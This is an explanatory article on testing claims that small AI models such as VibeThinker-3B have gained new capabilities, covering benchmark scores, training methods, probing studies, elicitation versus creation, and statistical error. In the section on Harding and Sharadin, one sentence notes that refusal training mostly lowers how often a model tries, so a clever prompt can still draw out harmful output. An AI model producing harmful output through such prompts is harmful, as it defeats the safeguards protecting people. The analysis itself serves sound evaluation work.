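# How to Test Claims That Small AI Models Have Gained New Capabilities

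## What is claimed when a small model is said to have a new capability?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and people usually measure its size by counting them. The largest open models of 2026 have about a trillion parameters. Here, a small model is one that can run on modest hardware, with a few million to roughly 10 billion (10B) parameters.

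Small models are cheap to run, and some work on a phone without an internet connection. Several developers have recently reported that these models can do long, hard reasoning, contrary to the common view in the industry. Typically, a team trains an existing small model further and announces that it now matches systems hundreds of times larger on a difficult test. Even when the score is accurate, quite different changes inside the model could have produced it.

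### Training and testing: the basic terms

A model first gets general training on a large amount of text. Any later training is called post-training, and the base model is the model as it was before the training in dispute.

The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect worked examples, each a problem x with a reference answer y, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y when shown x. This average falls as the reference answers become more likely, so the model learns to reproduce them. When a stronger model, the teacher, wrote the answers or the reasoning, the procedure is called distillation.

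Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts at problems, without written solutions. The model tries each problem several times, an automatic check accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. The check compares the final answer with the known one in mathematics and runs the code against test cases in programming. The model has to succeed at least once before there is anything to reward.

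Developers measure the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. A very common one is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with two papers a year, which together contain 30 problems with whole-number answers. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called the chain of thought, and it can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

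The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Because attempts vary, evaluators estimate it by averaging over many of them. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, so it can be much higher. For example, a model that solves a problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and, if its attempts are independent, a pass@32 of about 97%.

### VibeThinker-3B

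In June 2026 the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-3B, a model with 3B parameters. Its developers, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, place it in the same performance band as much larger flagship models of the time. These are some of the pass@1 scores they give, in per cent:

| Model | Parameters | AIME26 | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
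| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 94.3 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 84.0 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 94.2 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1T | 93.3 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

LiveCodeBench and OJBench are sets of competitive programming problems. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and tests knowledge as well as reasoning. The small model scores level with much larger models on AIME26. Its coding results are more mixed, since it keeps up with DeepSeek V3.2 on LiveCodeBench but scores 20 points below Gemini 3 Pro on OJBench. On GPQA-Diamond it trails even Qwen3.5-4B, which is nearly the same size.

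VibeThinker-3B began as Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Weibo team started post-training with distillation. It gathered problems with reliable answers, generated many variations on them, and had "strong teacher models", which the report does not name, write several complete solutions to each. For the variations, the team treated the answer reached in most of the teachers' attempts as correct. It then removed solutions with wrong answers or failing code.

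The student trained on this collection five times, then twice more on a harder subset. That subset included only solutions at least 5,000 tokens long, to problems where the team's earlier model, VibeThinker-1.5B, had failed on at least six of eight attempts.

The developers then applied RLVR to mathematics, then code, then science. They weighted each problem by w = exp(−γD), where D measures how far the model's success rate on that problem is from one half and the constant γ sets how sharply the weight falls as D grows. Problems that the model solves about half the time therefore count most. Before each phase, the developers removed every problem that the current model always or never solved. After the last phase, they distilled correct solutions from the different phases into a single model and finally trained it to follow instructions.

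To check that the skill extended beyond standard benchmarks, the developers ran the model on eight LeetCode programming contests from late April to the end of May 2026. Each contest had four problems, and the model got four independent tries at each, for a total of 32 problems and 128 submissions. LeetCode's hidden tests accepted 123 submissions, or 96.1%. On the public leaderboard the developers used for comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 122 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 111. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* gives the result as 123 of 128 problems, which overstates the number of problems fourfold. Four of the five failures came in one contest, which could mean that the model failed all four tries at a single problem.

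### A second set of scores, from voting

Some accounts of VibeThinker-3B give its AIME26 score as 97.1 instead of 94.3. The higher score comes from Claim-Level Reliability Assessment (CLR), a voting method that uses extra test-time compute (computation done while answering) without changing the model's parameters.

The model first answers each problem 32 times. From every attempt it extracts the final answer and five claims on which the solution depended. It then tries to refute or confirm each claim and marks it 1 or 0. The attempt's vote is the share of its claims that survived, raised to the fifth power:

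r = ((v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅) / 5)⁵

The method adds up the votes for each answer and picks the answer with the largest total. The fifth power sharply reduces an attempt's vote when any of its claims fail. An attempt whose five claims all survive has a vote of 1, an attempt with four surviving claims has 0.33, and an attempt with three has 0.08. If twelve attempts agree on an answer but each has only three surviving claims, their combined vote is still smaller than that of one attempt whose claims all survive.

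On AIME26 the gain, from 94.3 to 97.1, is less than one problem in thirty. The gain is larger on the 2025 problems of HMMT, another mathematics competition, where the score rises from 89.3 to 95.4. Xu and colleagues label these results pass@1 as well, since each run of the procedure ends in one answer and they average over eight runs. But each answer takes 32 full attempts plus the checking, and the rival models' scores in the same table do not come from CLR. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, would keep the CLR scores separate from the ordinary ones. That seems right, since the 97.1, unlike the 94.3, measures the model together with a procedure built around it.

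新浪科技's *刚刚，面壁智能开源端侧新王炸！2.5B 的速度，IMO & CMO 金牌的脑子* (2026), a promotional article from December, reports that the phone-sized model MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B scored 32 out of 42 on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, three points above the gold-medal cutoff. Two mathematicians graded the proofs. The article attributes the score to extra computation, which the model uses to write a proof, look for the step that fails, repair it and check again.

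"Small" is ambiguous here too. The model has 15B parameters and uses about 2.5B of them for each token, so it runs at the speed of a 2.5B model but takes up the storage of a 15B model.

### What the developers conclude, and what others doubt

Xu and colleagues generalize from their scores to what they call the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that reasoning about checkable problems uses a limited set of operations, such as searching, keeping to constraints, correcting errors and combining steps, and that a compact model can hold them all. In their view, knowledge of the world can't be reduced in this way. Every fact takes up room, so broad knowledge needs many parameters. They do not claim that a 3B model can replace a large general one.

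The hypothesis fits the gap between 94.3 on AIME26 and 70.2 on GPQA-Diamond. But the same gap would appear if the team had trained hardest on mathematics and code, and Qwen3.5-4B is some evidence that they did. It has only a third more parameters, yet it scores six points higher on GPQA-Diamond and ten points lower on AIME26, which looks more like a difference in training than a limit set by size. OJBench is also some evidence against the hypothesis, since its problems are as checkable as any and the large models still score well above the small one. A fair test would be to train models of several sizes on the same data and compare how the two kinds of score grow with size.

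Raschka finds the numbers impressive for a 3B model but points out limits in the evidence. The developers measured their own model but took rivals' scores from published reports and leaderboards, rather than running every model under the same set-up. They also published no controlled ablations (experiments that remove or replace one part of the training to measure its effect) for each stage, so nobody can say how much each stage contributed to the gain.

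Raschka's article discusses the report without adding any new tests. The LeetCode contests come closer to an outside check because LeetCode judged the solutions with its own hidden tests, although the developers still ran the model and chose the contests.

Users have raised other doubts on Hugging Face, the site where anyone can download the model. One asked why VibeThinker-3B identifies itself as DeepSeek. WeiboAI, the developers' account there, answered that some of the mathematical reasoning data came from open sources on the internet and might be of mixed origin. This may mean that the worked examples included text from DeepSeek's models, but it does not prove that the team chose DeepSeek as a teacher.

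The same user complained that the model often stops before it has finished thinking, and the developers replied that hard problems may need a limit of 60,000 to 100,000 tokens. In another thread, WeiboAI admitted that the model has a problem with longer conversations and said the team had focused on single questions. These complaints do little to undermine the benchmark scores, but they show that the scores hold only under narrow conditions.

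When someone asked for the data and training code, WeiboAI said the data came from public datasets, with added filtering and synthesis, and gave no release date. Outsiders can therefore repeat the tests but not the training.

### Four claims in one headline

"A 3B model now reasons like a 671B model" can carry at least four separate claims:

1. The score rose. On this benchmark, under these settings, the model gets more answers right than it did before.
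2. An existing skill became reliable. The base model could already solve such problems now and then, and post-training made the successes regular.
3. The model copied a skill from a teacher. Some stronger system could do the task, and its written reasoning carried the method over.
4. Training found a skill that nobody supplied. The base model could not do the task, no worked example contained the method, and the model arrived at it through trial and reward.

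More than one of these claims can be true of the same model, and the combination may differ between algebra and programming. Each claim needs different evidence. A before-and-after comparison is enough to show that a score rose. To show that a skill is new, an evaluator has to rule out both that the base model already had it in an unreliable form and that the training data contained a source for it.

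The training recipe for VibeThinker-3B suggests mainly copying and improved reliability. Teacher models wrote the solutions used in the first stage. The developers' theory is that this stage builds up a wide range of solutions and RLVR then amplifies the correct ones, which amounts to making a skill more reliable. Their filter fits this theory because it kept the model from practising on problems it had failed on every attempt.

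A model could still discover new methods by practicing on problems it solves one time in ten, and those methods might later work on problems it never solved. The report's wording also leaves the matter open, since it uses "eliciting" reasoning capabilities in one place and "capability construction" in another.

The obvious first step is to check the base model's scores, but the report does not include them. Its three results tables compare VibeThinker-3B with more than forty other models, but omit both the base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and the model after distillation and before RLVR. Readers therefore cannot work out how much the scores rose, let alone why.

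The team's earlier report is better on this point. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, describe VibeThinker-1.5B, which started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and they print the base model's scores next to the final ones:

| Benchmark | Base model | VibeThinker-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 58.5 | 95.0 |
| AIME25 | 4.3 | 74.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 0.0 | 51.1 |
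| GPQA-Diamond | 16.4 | 46.7 |

The scores rose, but the base model already solved more than half the problems on MATH-500, so greater reliability could account for much of the gain. On LiveCodeBench, the base model scored 0.0, so the gain there looks like an entirely new skill.

The base model's 16.4% on GPQA-Diamond is a reason for caution, though, because the questions have four options and blind guessing should earn about 25%. A model that does worse than guessing is probably sometimes failing to give its answer in a form that the marking program accepts. The same problem could explain part of the zero on code. A base-model row records only how the model did when prompted in one particular way, so it doesn't show what the model might have done with more tries or a better prompt.

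Four terms help distinguish these cases. A model *contains* a capability when it has the ingredients of a skill but does not show that skill in ordinary use. An evaluator *elicits* a contained capability by bringing it out through prompting, sampling or light training. A model *demonstrates* a capability when it succeeds reliably at a task under stated conditions. It *acquires* one when training gives it a skill that nobody could get the base model to show within a stated budget.

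The definition of a capability has to include a budget, because with unlimited tries almost any model would eventually produce almost any proof. A model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can produce within a finite budget of sampling and search, is what counts in practice.

By these definitions, and according to its developers' figures, VibeThinker-3B has demonstrated competition mathematics at a high level. Whether it acquired that capability or someone elicited it also depends on what Qwen2.5-Coder-3B could already do.

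### What depends on the answer

Someone who only wants a cheap way to solve olympiad problems can ignore most of this. It matters more to anyone who has to judge whether a model could do something it hasn't yet done.

Some safety assessments use a model's size, or the amount of computation used to train it, as a proxy for its capabilities. VibeThinker-1.5B shows that post-training, the last stage of training, can take little computation. Xu and colleagues put its post-training at about 3,900 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $7,800 at rental prices, compared with $294,000 for DeepSeek R1. VibeThinker-1.5B beat R1 on AIME25, although R1 is more than 400 times larger. The $7,800 excludes the base model's general training and any cost of building the teacher models.

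If training on that scale can add a dangerous skill to a small model, anyone with a few thousand dollars can make an assessment of the base model out of date. If the training only elicits a skill the base model already had, assessors could have found it with better tests. If the skill came from a teacher model, the student's size and training cost are poor guides to what it can do, and assessors would need to know whose reasoning it learned from. VibeThinker-3B's developers have not fully disclosed this.

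## When does a model have a capability rather than merely contain it?

VibeThinker-1.5B's base model scored zero on LiveCodeBench, which could mean either that it lacked the skill or that the test failed to detect it. Psychologists have long had the same problem with infants and animals, and they deal with it by separating competence, the underlying knowledge or ability, from performance, which is what a subject does when prompted. A competent subject can still perform badly because of a confusing question or poor coordination.

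The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that research comparing people with machines has neglected it. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists staged puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, infants stared longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them.

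Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so one project raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability than an ordinary chimpanzee's failure to speak, because the researchers had already removed the most obvious obstacle. Similarly, a model's score of zero on a benchmark is weak evidence that it lacks a capability until someone has tried to remove the obstacles.

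Small models seem to lose more to such obstacles than large ones. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models with 1B to 70B parameters, all without post-training. They measured four skills, each in a more and a less demanding way. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to find the price of the coat. In the more demanding version, the model had to write the answer. In the less demanding version, the researchers only checked whether the model gave the correct answer, $1.50, a higher probability than the tempting wrong one. For grammar and word prediction, they asked the model a question about the text in the more demanding version and measured the probabilities it gave to the text itself in the less demanding one.

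The gap between the two methods shrank as the models grew. The trend was statistically significant for three of the four skills, but not for puzzles like the one about the coat. The Pythia family of models showed little change with size. Guessing may explain part of the gap, since a model with no skill picks the right one of two answers half the time but almost never writes it. Guessing can't explain the result on word prediction, where Hu and Frank compared the probability of the same word under both methods.

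A low score for a small base model is therefore especially suspect, because post-training that only teaches the model to cope with the test could look like a new skill. The gentler tests have a drawback too. A model that ranks the right answer above one wrong answer might never produce the right answer unaided, in which case it contains the capability but hasn't demonstrated it.

### Would it succeed if it tried?

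In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) try to turn this distinction into a definition. They begin with the account they think machine-learning researchers already use, that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, including the prompt and the way of sampling the output. On this account, a model can have a capability even if it fails when given a bad prompt, but it also counts as having one when it succeeds by accident. For example, if a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever it is asked, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the correct answer without adding. Similarly, a model that has memorized the answers to a test can pass without having the capability being tested.

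They propose that a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model tries to add if aiming at addition explains its output better than any alternative, such as copying a number from the prompt. Trying in this sense doesn't require will or intention.

Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part test for this. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and it should stay the same when the change doesn't matter. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but replacing the + sign with "plus" should not. The model that was told to output 57 fails the first part. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 might also output 57, but it would fail the second part.

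To apply the definition, an evaluator asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions and discards every output that doesn't count as an attempt. The model has the capability if the remaining attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions. The evaluator has to decide in advance what counts as an attempt, because otherwise it would be easy to discard the failures and keep the successes.

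Harding and Sharadin's account helps explain why some interventions change scores. On this account, a few solved examples in the prompt help a model try the intended task, while a chain of thought makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces how often it tries, which is why a clever prompt can still get the harmful output. The base model scored 16.4% on GPQA-Diamond, which is worse than guessing, possibly in part because it was not trying in this sense.

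The definition runs into several difficulties, some of which Harding and Sharadin point out themselves. In translation, almost any change to the sentence changes the correct answer, so there may be no irrelevant change to test with. If a model tries to answer only a narrow range of questions, its successes are weak evidence of how it would do on the rest. And we can't always tell from behaviour alone which explanation of an output is best.

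Random sampling also makes the test harder to apply. The output should stay the same when nothing relevant has changed, but a model that writes long chains of thought can give different answers to the same prompt. An evaluator would have to compare how often each answer appears, which takes many more samples. The definition also requires a model to succeed "reliably." A model that solves a problem once in ten genuine attempts therefore doesn't have the capability, even though a little training may be enough to make it succeed nearly every time. The definition doesn't distinguish this model from one that would never solve the problem.

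The hardest case is a model trained so thoroughly against some behaviour that no prompt can make it try. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say the training had removed the ability. To handle this case, Harding and Sharadin suggest counting only the actions practically available to the model, an idea borrowed from work on human abilities. They measure availability by the probability that the model produces the action, which leaves open how small that probability can be and still count.

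### Information inside the network

Behavioural tests can be inconclusive, so researchers also look inside the network. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small separate classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from these hidden states. A probe's success doesn't by itself show that the model knows the property.

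But the probe has also had training, so it may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check for this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word has which label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

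selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A simple linear probe got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A more powerful probe, a small neural network, got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe could have learned almost any labelling, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%.

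*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, and recent experiments still run them. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), however, a probe built from prompts reached 74.48% on random labels. That score would make the probe look unselective, but other tests in the same paper pointed the other way. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. A hidden state usually carries the identity of its word, which is all the control task needs, so a high control score may reflect the hidden states as well as the probe.

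Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the model contains the information. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that researchers train the probe after the model and separately from it, so the probe's success doesn't show whether the model uses that information. A direct way to check is to delete the information and see whether the model performs worse.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions in the hidden states that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94%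 of words correctly. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

BERT clearly relied on information about parts of speech, since removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. A probe could identify the starts of phrases with accuracy well above the baseline, yet BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, but this is harder to judge from the table because removing them took 738 directions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much harm.

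A removal test can also miss information that the model uses. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) warns that an unchanged score doesn't prove that the model ignored the removed information, because hidden states can hold the same information redundantly. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier layer than the one they edited. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) argues that the relevant question is whether a model already uses the information, not whether it could be trained to use it. For a claim about new capabilities, this distinction separates what the base model could already do from what further training could have made it do.

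In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. They let each model write a chain of thought and saved its hidden states. Then they asked the same question again, told the model to answer immediately, and replaced one hidden state in the second run with a saved one. On average, 17% of the saved states for Llama and 28% for Qwen led to a correct answer.

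For each question, the researchers averaged the states that had worked, subtracted half the average of those that had failed, and turned the model's last hidden state in the resulting direction before it answered. Llama's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it wrote a full chain of thought. Qwen's rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% with a full chain of thought. The answers took about 19 tokens instead of a couple of hundred.

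Mehrafarin and Konstas used the answer key to decide which states had worked, so they could build a direction only for a question whose answer they already knew. When they used the average direction for a whole task instead, the gain disappeared, with Llama at 46% and Qwen at 50%. The original gain therefore doesn't show that nearly half of what these models could do had gone unused. On a yes-or-no question, a state that only pushes the model towards "yes" would also count as working whenever the answer is yes. That can't explain much of the result in arithmetic, where lucky correct answers are rare. On one arithmetic problem, the model got −40 when it answered directly and 80 with a chain of thought, but the turned model wrote four short lines and reached the correct answer, 48. Useful information was evidently present in the network, but the model couldn't choose the right state without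 help from someone who knew the answer.

### Accessible support

The solutions a model can reach without an answer key depend on how likely it is to produce them and how many attempts it gets. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) builds on this to distinguish two effects of training. Elicitation makes behaviours within the model's accessible support more likely, while creation, which corresponds to acquisition, extends that support to behaviours that were previously out of reach. The paper rejects the common view that supervised fine-tuning imitates while reinforcement learning discovers.

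They start from a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good responses but penalizes the model for moving far from where it began. Let p₀(y|x) be the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x, let q(y|x) be the probability after training, and let R(x, y) be the reward. Training looks for the q that maximizes

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from q. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p₀) = Σ q(y|x) log[q(y|x)/p₀(y|x)], which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The constant β controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the base model.

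The best q has a simple form. The probabilities must sum to one, so we add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each q(y|x) to zero:

R(x, y) − β(log[q(y|x)/p₀(y|x)] + 1) − λ = 0

Solving for q gives

q\*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Training of this kind takes the base model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the reward. For any two responses a and b, Z cancels and leaves

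log[q\*(a|x)/q\*(b|x)] = log[p₀(a|x)/p₀(b|x)] + [R(x, a) − R(x, b)]/β

A rare response overtakes a common one when its advantage in reward, divided by β, is larger than its disadvantage in log-probability. (Li and Liu borrow their vocabulary from physics, with negative reward as energy. They call β an inverse temperature at one point, but in their formulas it acts as the temperature.)

Suppose a base model uses a correct method on some problem with probability 0.01 and a wrong one with probability 0.60. The correct method earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.2. The reward gap divided by β is 5, so training multiplies the odds of the correct method against the wrong one by e⁵, or about 148. Those odds go from 60 to 1 against to about 2.5 to 1 in favour. The probability of the correct method rises from 1% to 60%, and that of the wrong method falls from 60% to 24%. On a benchmark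 of such problems, the trained model would appear to have learned to do something it couldn't do before, although training added no new method.

The formula describes an ideal end point that real training may never reach. If a correct method starts with a probability of one in a million, the formula raises it to only about 0.015% at β = 0.2. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is e²⁰, about 485 million, and the formula puts the method at 99.8%. But training can reward only what it samples, and it would need about a million attempts to sample this method once, so the number of attempts limits training long before the formula does.

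Supervised fine-tuning fits the same scheme, but uses worked examples instead of a reward. Training on examples that follow a distribution p_ex has the same ideal result as giving each response a reward of β log[p_ex(y|x)/p₀(y|x)]. This reward is modest when the base model already produces such responses occasionally. It grows without limit as the base model's probability p₀ approaches zero, and training can then no longer be described as reweighting responses the model already produced. Li and Liu use this to mark the boundary between eliciting a capability and creating one.

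They divide possible behaviours into four regions:

| Region | What the base model does | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Basin | Produces the behaviour routinely | Make it steadier, as with a format or a style |
| Tail | Produces it rarely, but often enough to turn up in many attempts | Make the rare successes common |
| Barrier | Almost never gets through the unlikely steps that lead to it | Change how the model produces its attempts, for example with search, tools or rewards for single steps |
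| Unsupported | Never produces it | Bring in something new, such as more general training or a different architecture |

Gains in the first two regions count as elicitation. Evaluators commonly use the base model's pass@k to recognize the tail.

If a proof has ten steps and a model gets each step right one time in ten, a complete attempt succeeds once in ten billion tries, so ordinary sampling will almost never find the proof. Adding a checker that confirms each step before the model goes on, without changing the model, reduces this to about a hundred short attempts, ten per step.

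This example also shows a weakness in the account. Li and Liu include search in the budget that defines accessible support, but they also list search among the things that can expand that support. The ten-step proof is therefore within the model's accessible support only if the model has a step checker. Anyone claiming that training created a capability would have to specify whether the starting point is the model with the checker or without it.

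Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities, especially where checking an answer is easier than writing one, but they credit the search, tools or new information that accompany it rather than the reward alone. They think supervised fine-tuning can also do more than bring out existing capabilities, since the worked examples may come from a stronger model or a long search. On this view, VibeThinker-3B's distillation stage could have created capabilities in the student if the teachers' solutions used methods that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B would practically never have produced.

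Accessible support is hard to measure, which makes all this less useful. Li and Liu say that it is a diagnostic concept with no unique estimator, and that it depends on the model, the sampling method, how success is judged and the computing budget. Two careful evaluators can therefore reach different verdicts on the same model.

### If every output is possible, does a model contain everything?

At each step, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so every text also has a probability above zero. This seems to imply that every model contains every capability and that training has never created one.

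In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a model as having the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a nonzero probability. From this they conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a relative of RLVR in which the reward reflects people's preferences, doesn't fundamentally extend a base model's capabilities. The reweighting formula supports this up to a point, since multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. But if the base model's probabilities are never exactly zero, the conclusion is trivially true and we learn nothing from it about any particular model.

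Harding and Sharadin give a good example against defining a capability as merely being able to produce the right answers. They imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token at random, with equal probability. It can produce any answer a real language model can, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce a particular ten-token answer only about once in 10⁵⁰ tries. If a definition implies that UNIFORM is capable of mathematics, law and medicine, it can't help us tell models apart.

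A stated budget avoids this problem, and researchers have proposed explicit thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's capability if the model's chance of solving it in one attempt exceeds a threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds. A model effectively can't solve a problem if its success rate is below the lower threshold and reliably can if the rate is above the higher one, while rates in between are uncertain. The lower threshold comes from a statistical rule of thumb. If a model fails all of K attempts, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is no higher than about 3/K, which is about 0.023 for 128 failures.

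In the example above, the correct method had a probability of 0.01, so it is out of reach by the 0.023 threshold but within reach by the 0.001 threshold. An evaluator who made 128 attempts would have a 28% chance of never seeing it, yet training could raise its probability to 60%.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) shows that a useful starting point can lie far below such thresholds. Qu used two simple operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Qu fine-tuned three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, until each could perform either operation alone almost perfectly. The fine-tuning examples never mixed the two. Qu then tested the models on 150 problems that required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind. No model solved any of the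 problems, even with 64 attempts at each.

All three then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The two Qwen models stayed at zero, but Gemma-3-1B then solved the test problems on 47.6% of attempts. Qu found in the training logs that, before the reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once when given 64 attempts at each. Those few successes were apparently enough for training to build on.

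If Gemma solved each of the six problems only once, its success rate on the training problems was about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts on the test problems would probably have produced no successes. The zero on the test was accurate, but it was a poor guide to what training could do. Qu concludes that "effective support" depends on the problems and the sampling method as well as the number of attempts. Gemma acquired a new capability if we judge by 64 attempts on each test problem, but if we judge by the 128,000 attempts on the training problems, it already had a very unreliable form of the capability, which training made more reliable.

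The experiment also distinguishes between a model that contains whole solutions but rarely produces them and a model that contains only the parts. All three of Qu's models had the parts, but for two of them that was not enough. Failing a test of the parts also does not prove that a model lacks them. Qu trained other versions of the models on 300 examples that mixed the two operations, without training them separately on the second. These versions still scored close to zero when asked for the second operation alone, although they sometimes used it correctly inside a longer solution.

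The right number of attempts to allow depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who uses a model directly might try a problem two or three times, so a success rate of 1 in 21,000 is effectively zero. A training run can make hundreds of thousands of attempts and keep the successes, so an assessor who wants to know what further training could bring out of a small model needs to allow closer to that many.

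## Is the gain larger than chance and unequal testing could produce?

An evaluator has to check that a gain is real before asking where it came from. A trained model can outscore its base model because the questions happened to suit it, or because it was tested with a better prompt, a higher limit on reasoning tokens or more lenient grading. Any of these can add more points than the gains developers announce.

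### How much 30 questions can show

VibeThinker-3B's 94.3 on AIME26 is an average over 64 attempts at each of 30 problems. The claim built on it is about competition mathematics in general, so the 30 problems matter as a sample of what a competition might set. Another 30 would have given a different score. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies between such samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for n questions marked right or wrong, where p is the share answered correctly:

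SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.943 and n = 30, this comes to 0.042, or 4.2 points, which is an upper limit on the error from the choice of questions. The error would be that large if the model always solved some problems and never solved the others, and zero if it solved every problem 94.3% of the time. The published averages don't show which case is closer to the truth. A single problem counts for 3.3 points, so DeepSeek V3.2 (0.1 points lower) and Gemini 3 Pro (2.6 points lower) are both less than one problem behind.

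Making 64 attempts at each problem doesn't remove this error. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

variance = (V + W/K)/n

V is the variance of the model's success rate across problems, W is the average variance of single attempts at the same problem, and K is the number of attempts per problem. More attempts reduce only W's contribution to the standard error. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. On a 30-problem test, the standard error would be 9.1 percentage points with one attempt per problem and 5.4 with 64, and no number of attempts would bring it below 5.3.

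Attempts at the same problem aren't independent, so Miller warns against treating them as separate observations. Doing so with the 1,920 attempts would give an error of only 0.5 points. The same applies to VibeThinker-3B's 128 LeetCode submissions, which cover only 32 problems. The error on its 96.1% acceptance rate could be as large as 3.4 points, which is more than its one-submission lead over GPT-5.2.

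Even a standard error of 4.2 points may understate the uncertainty. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so here it is 94.3 ± 8.3, which goes above 100. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such formulas work for benchmarks with thousands of questions but estimate uncertainty poorly for small ones. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that can't go above 100, runs from about 80 to 99.

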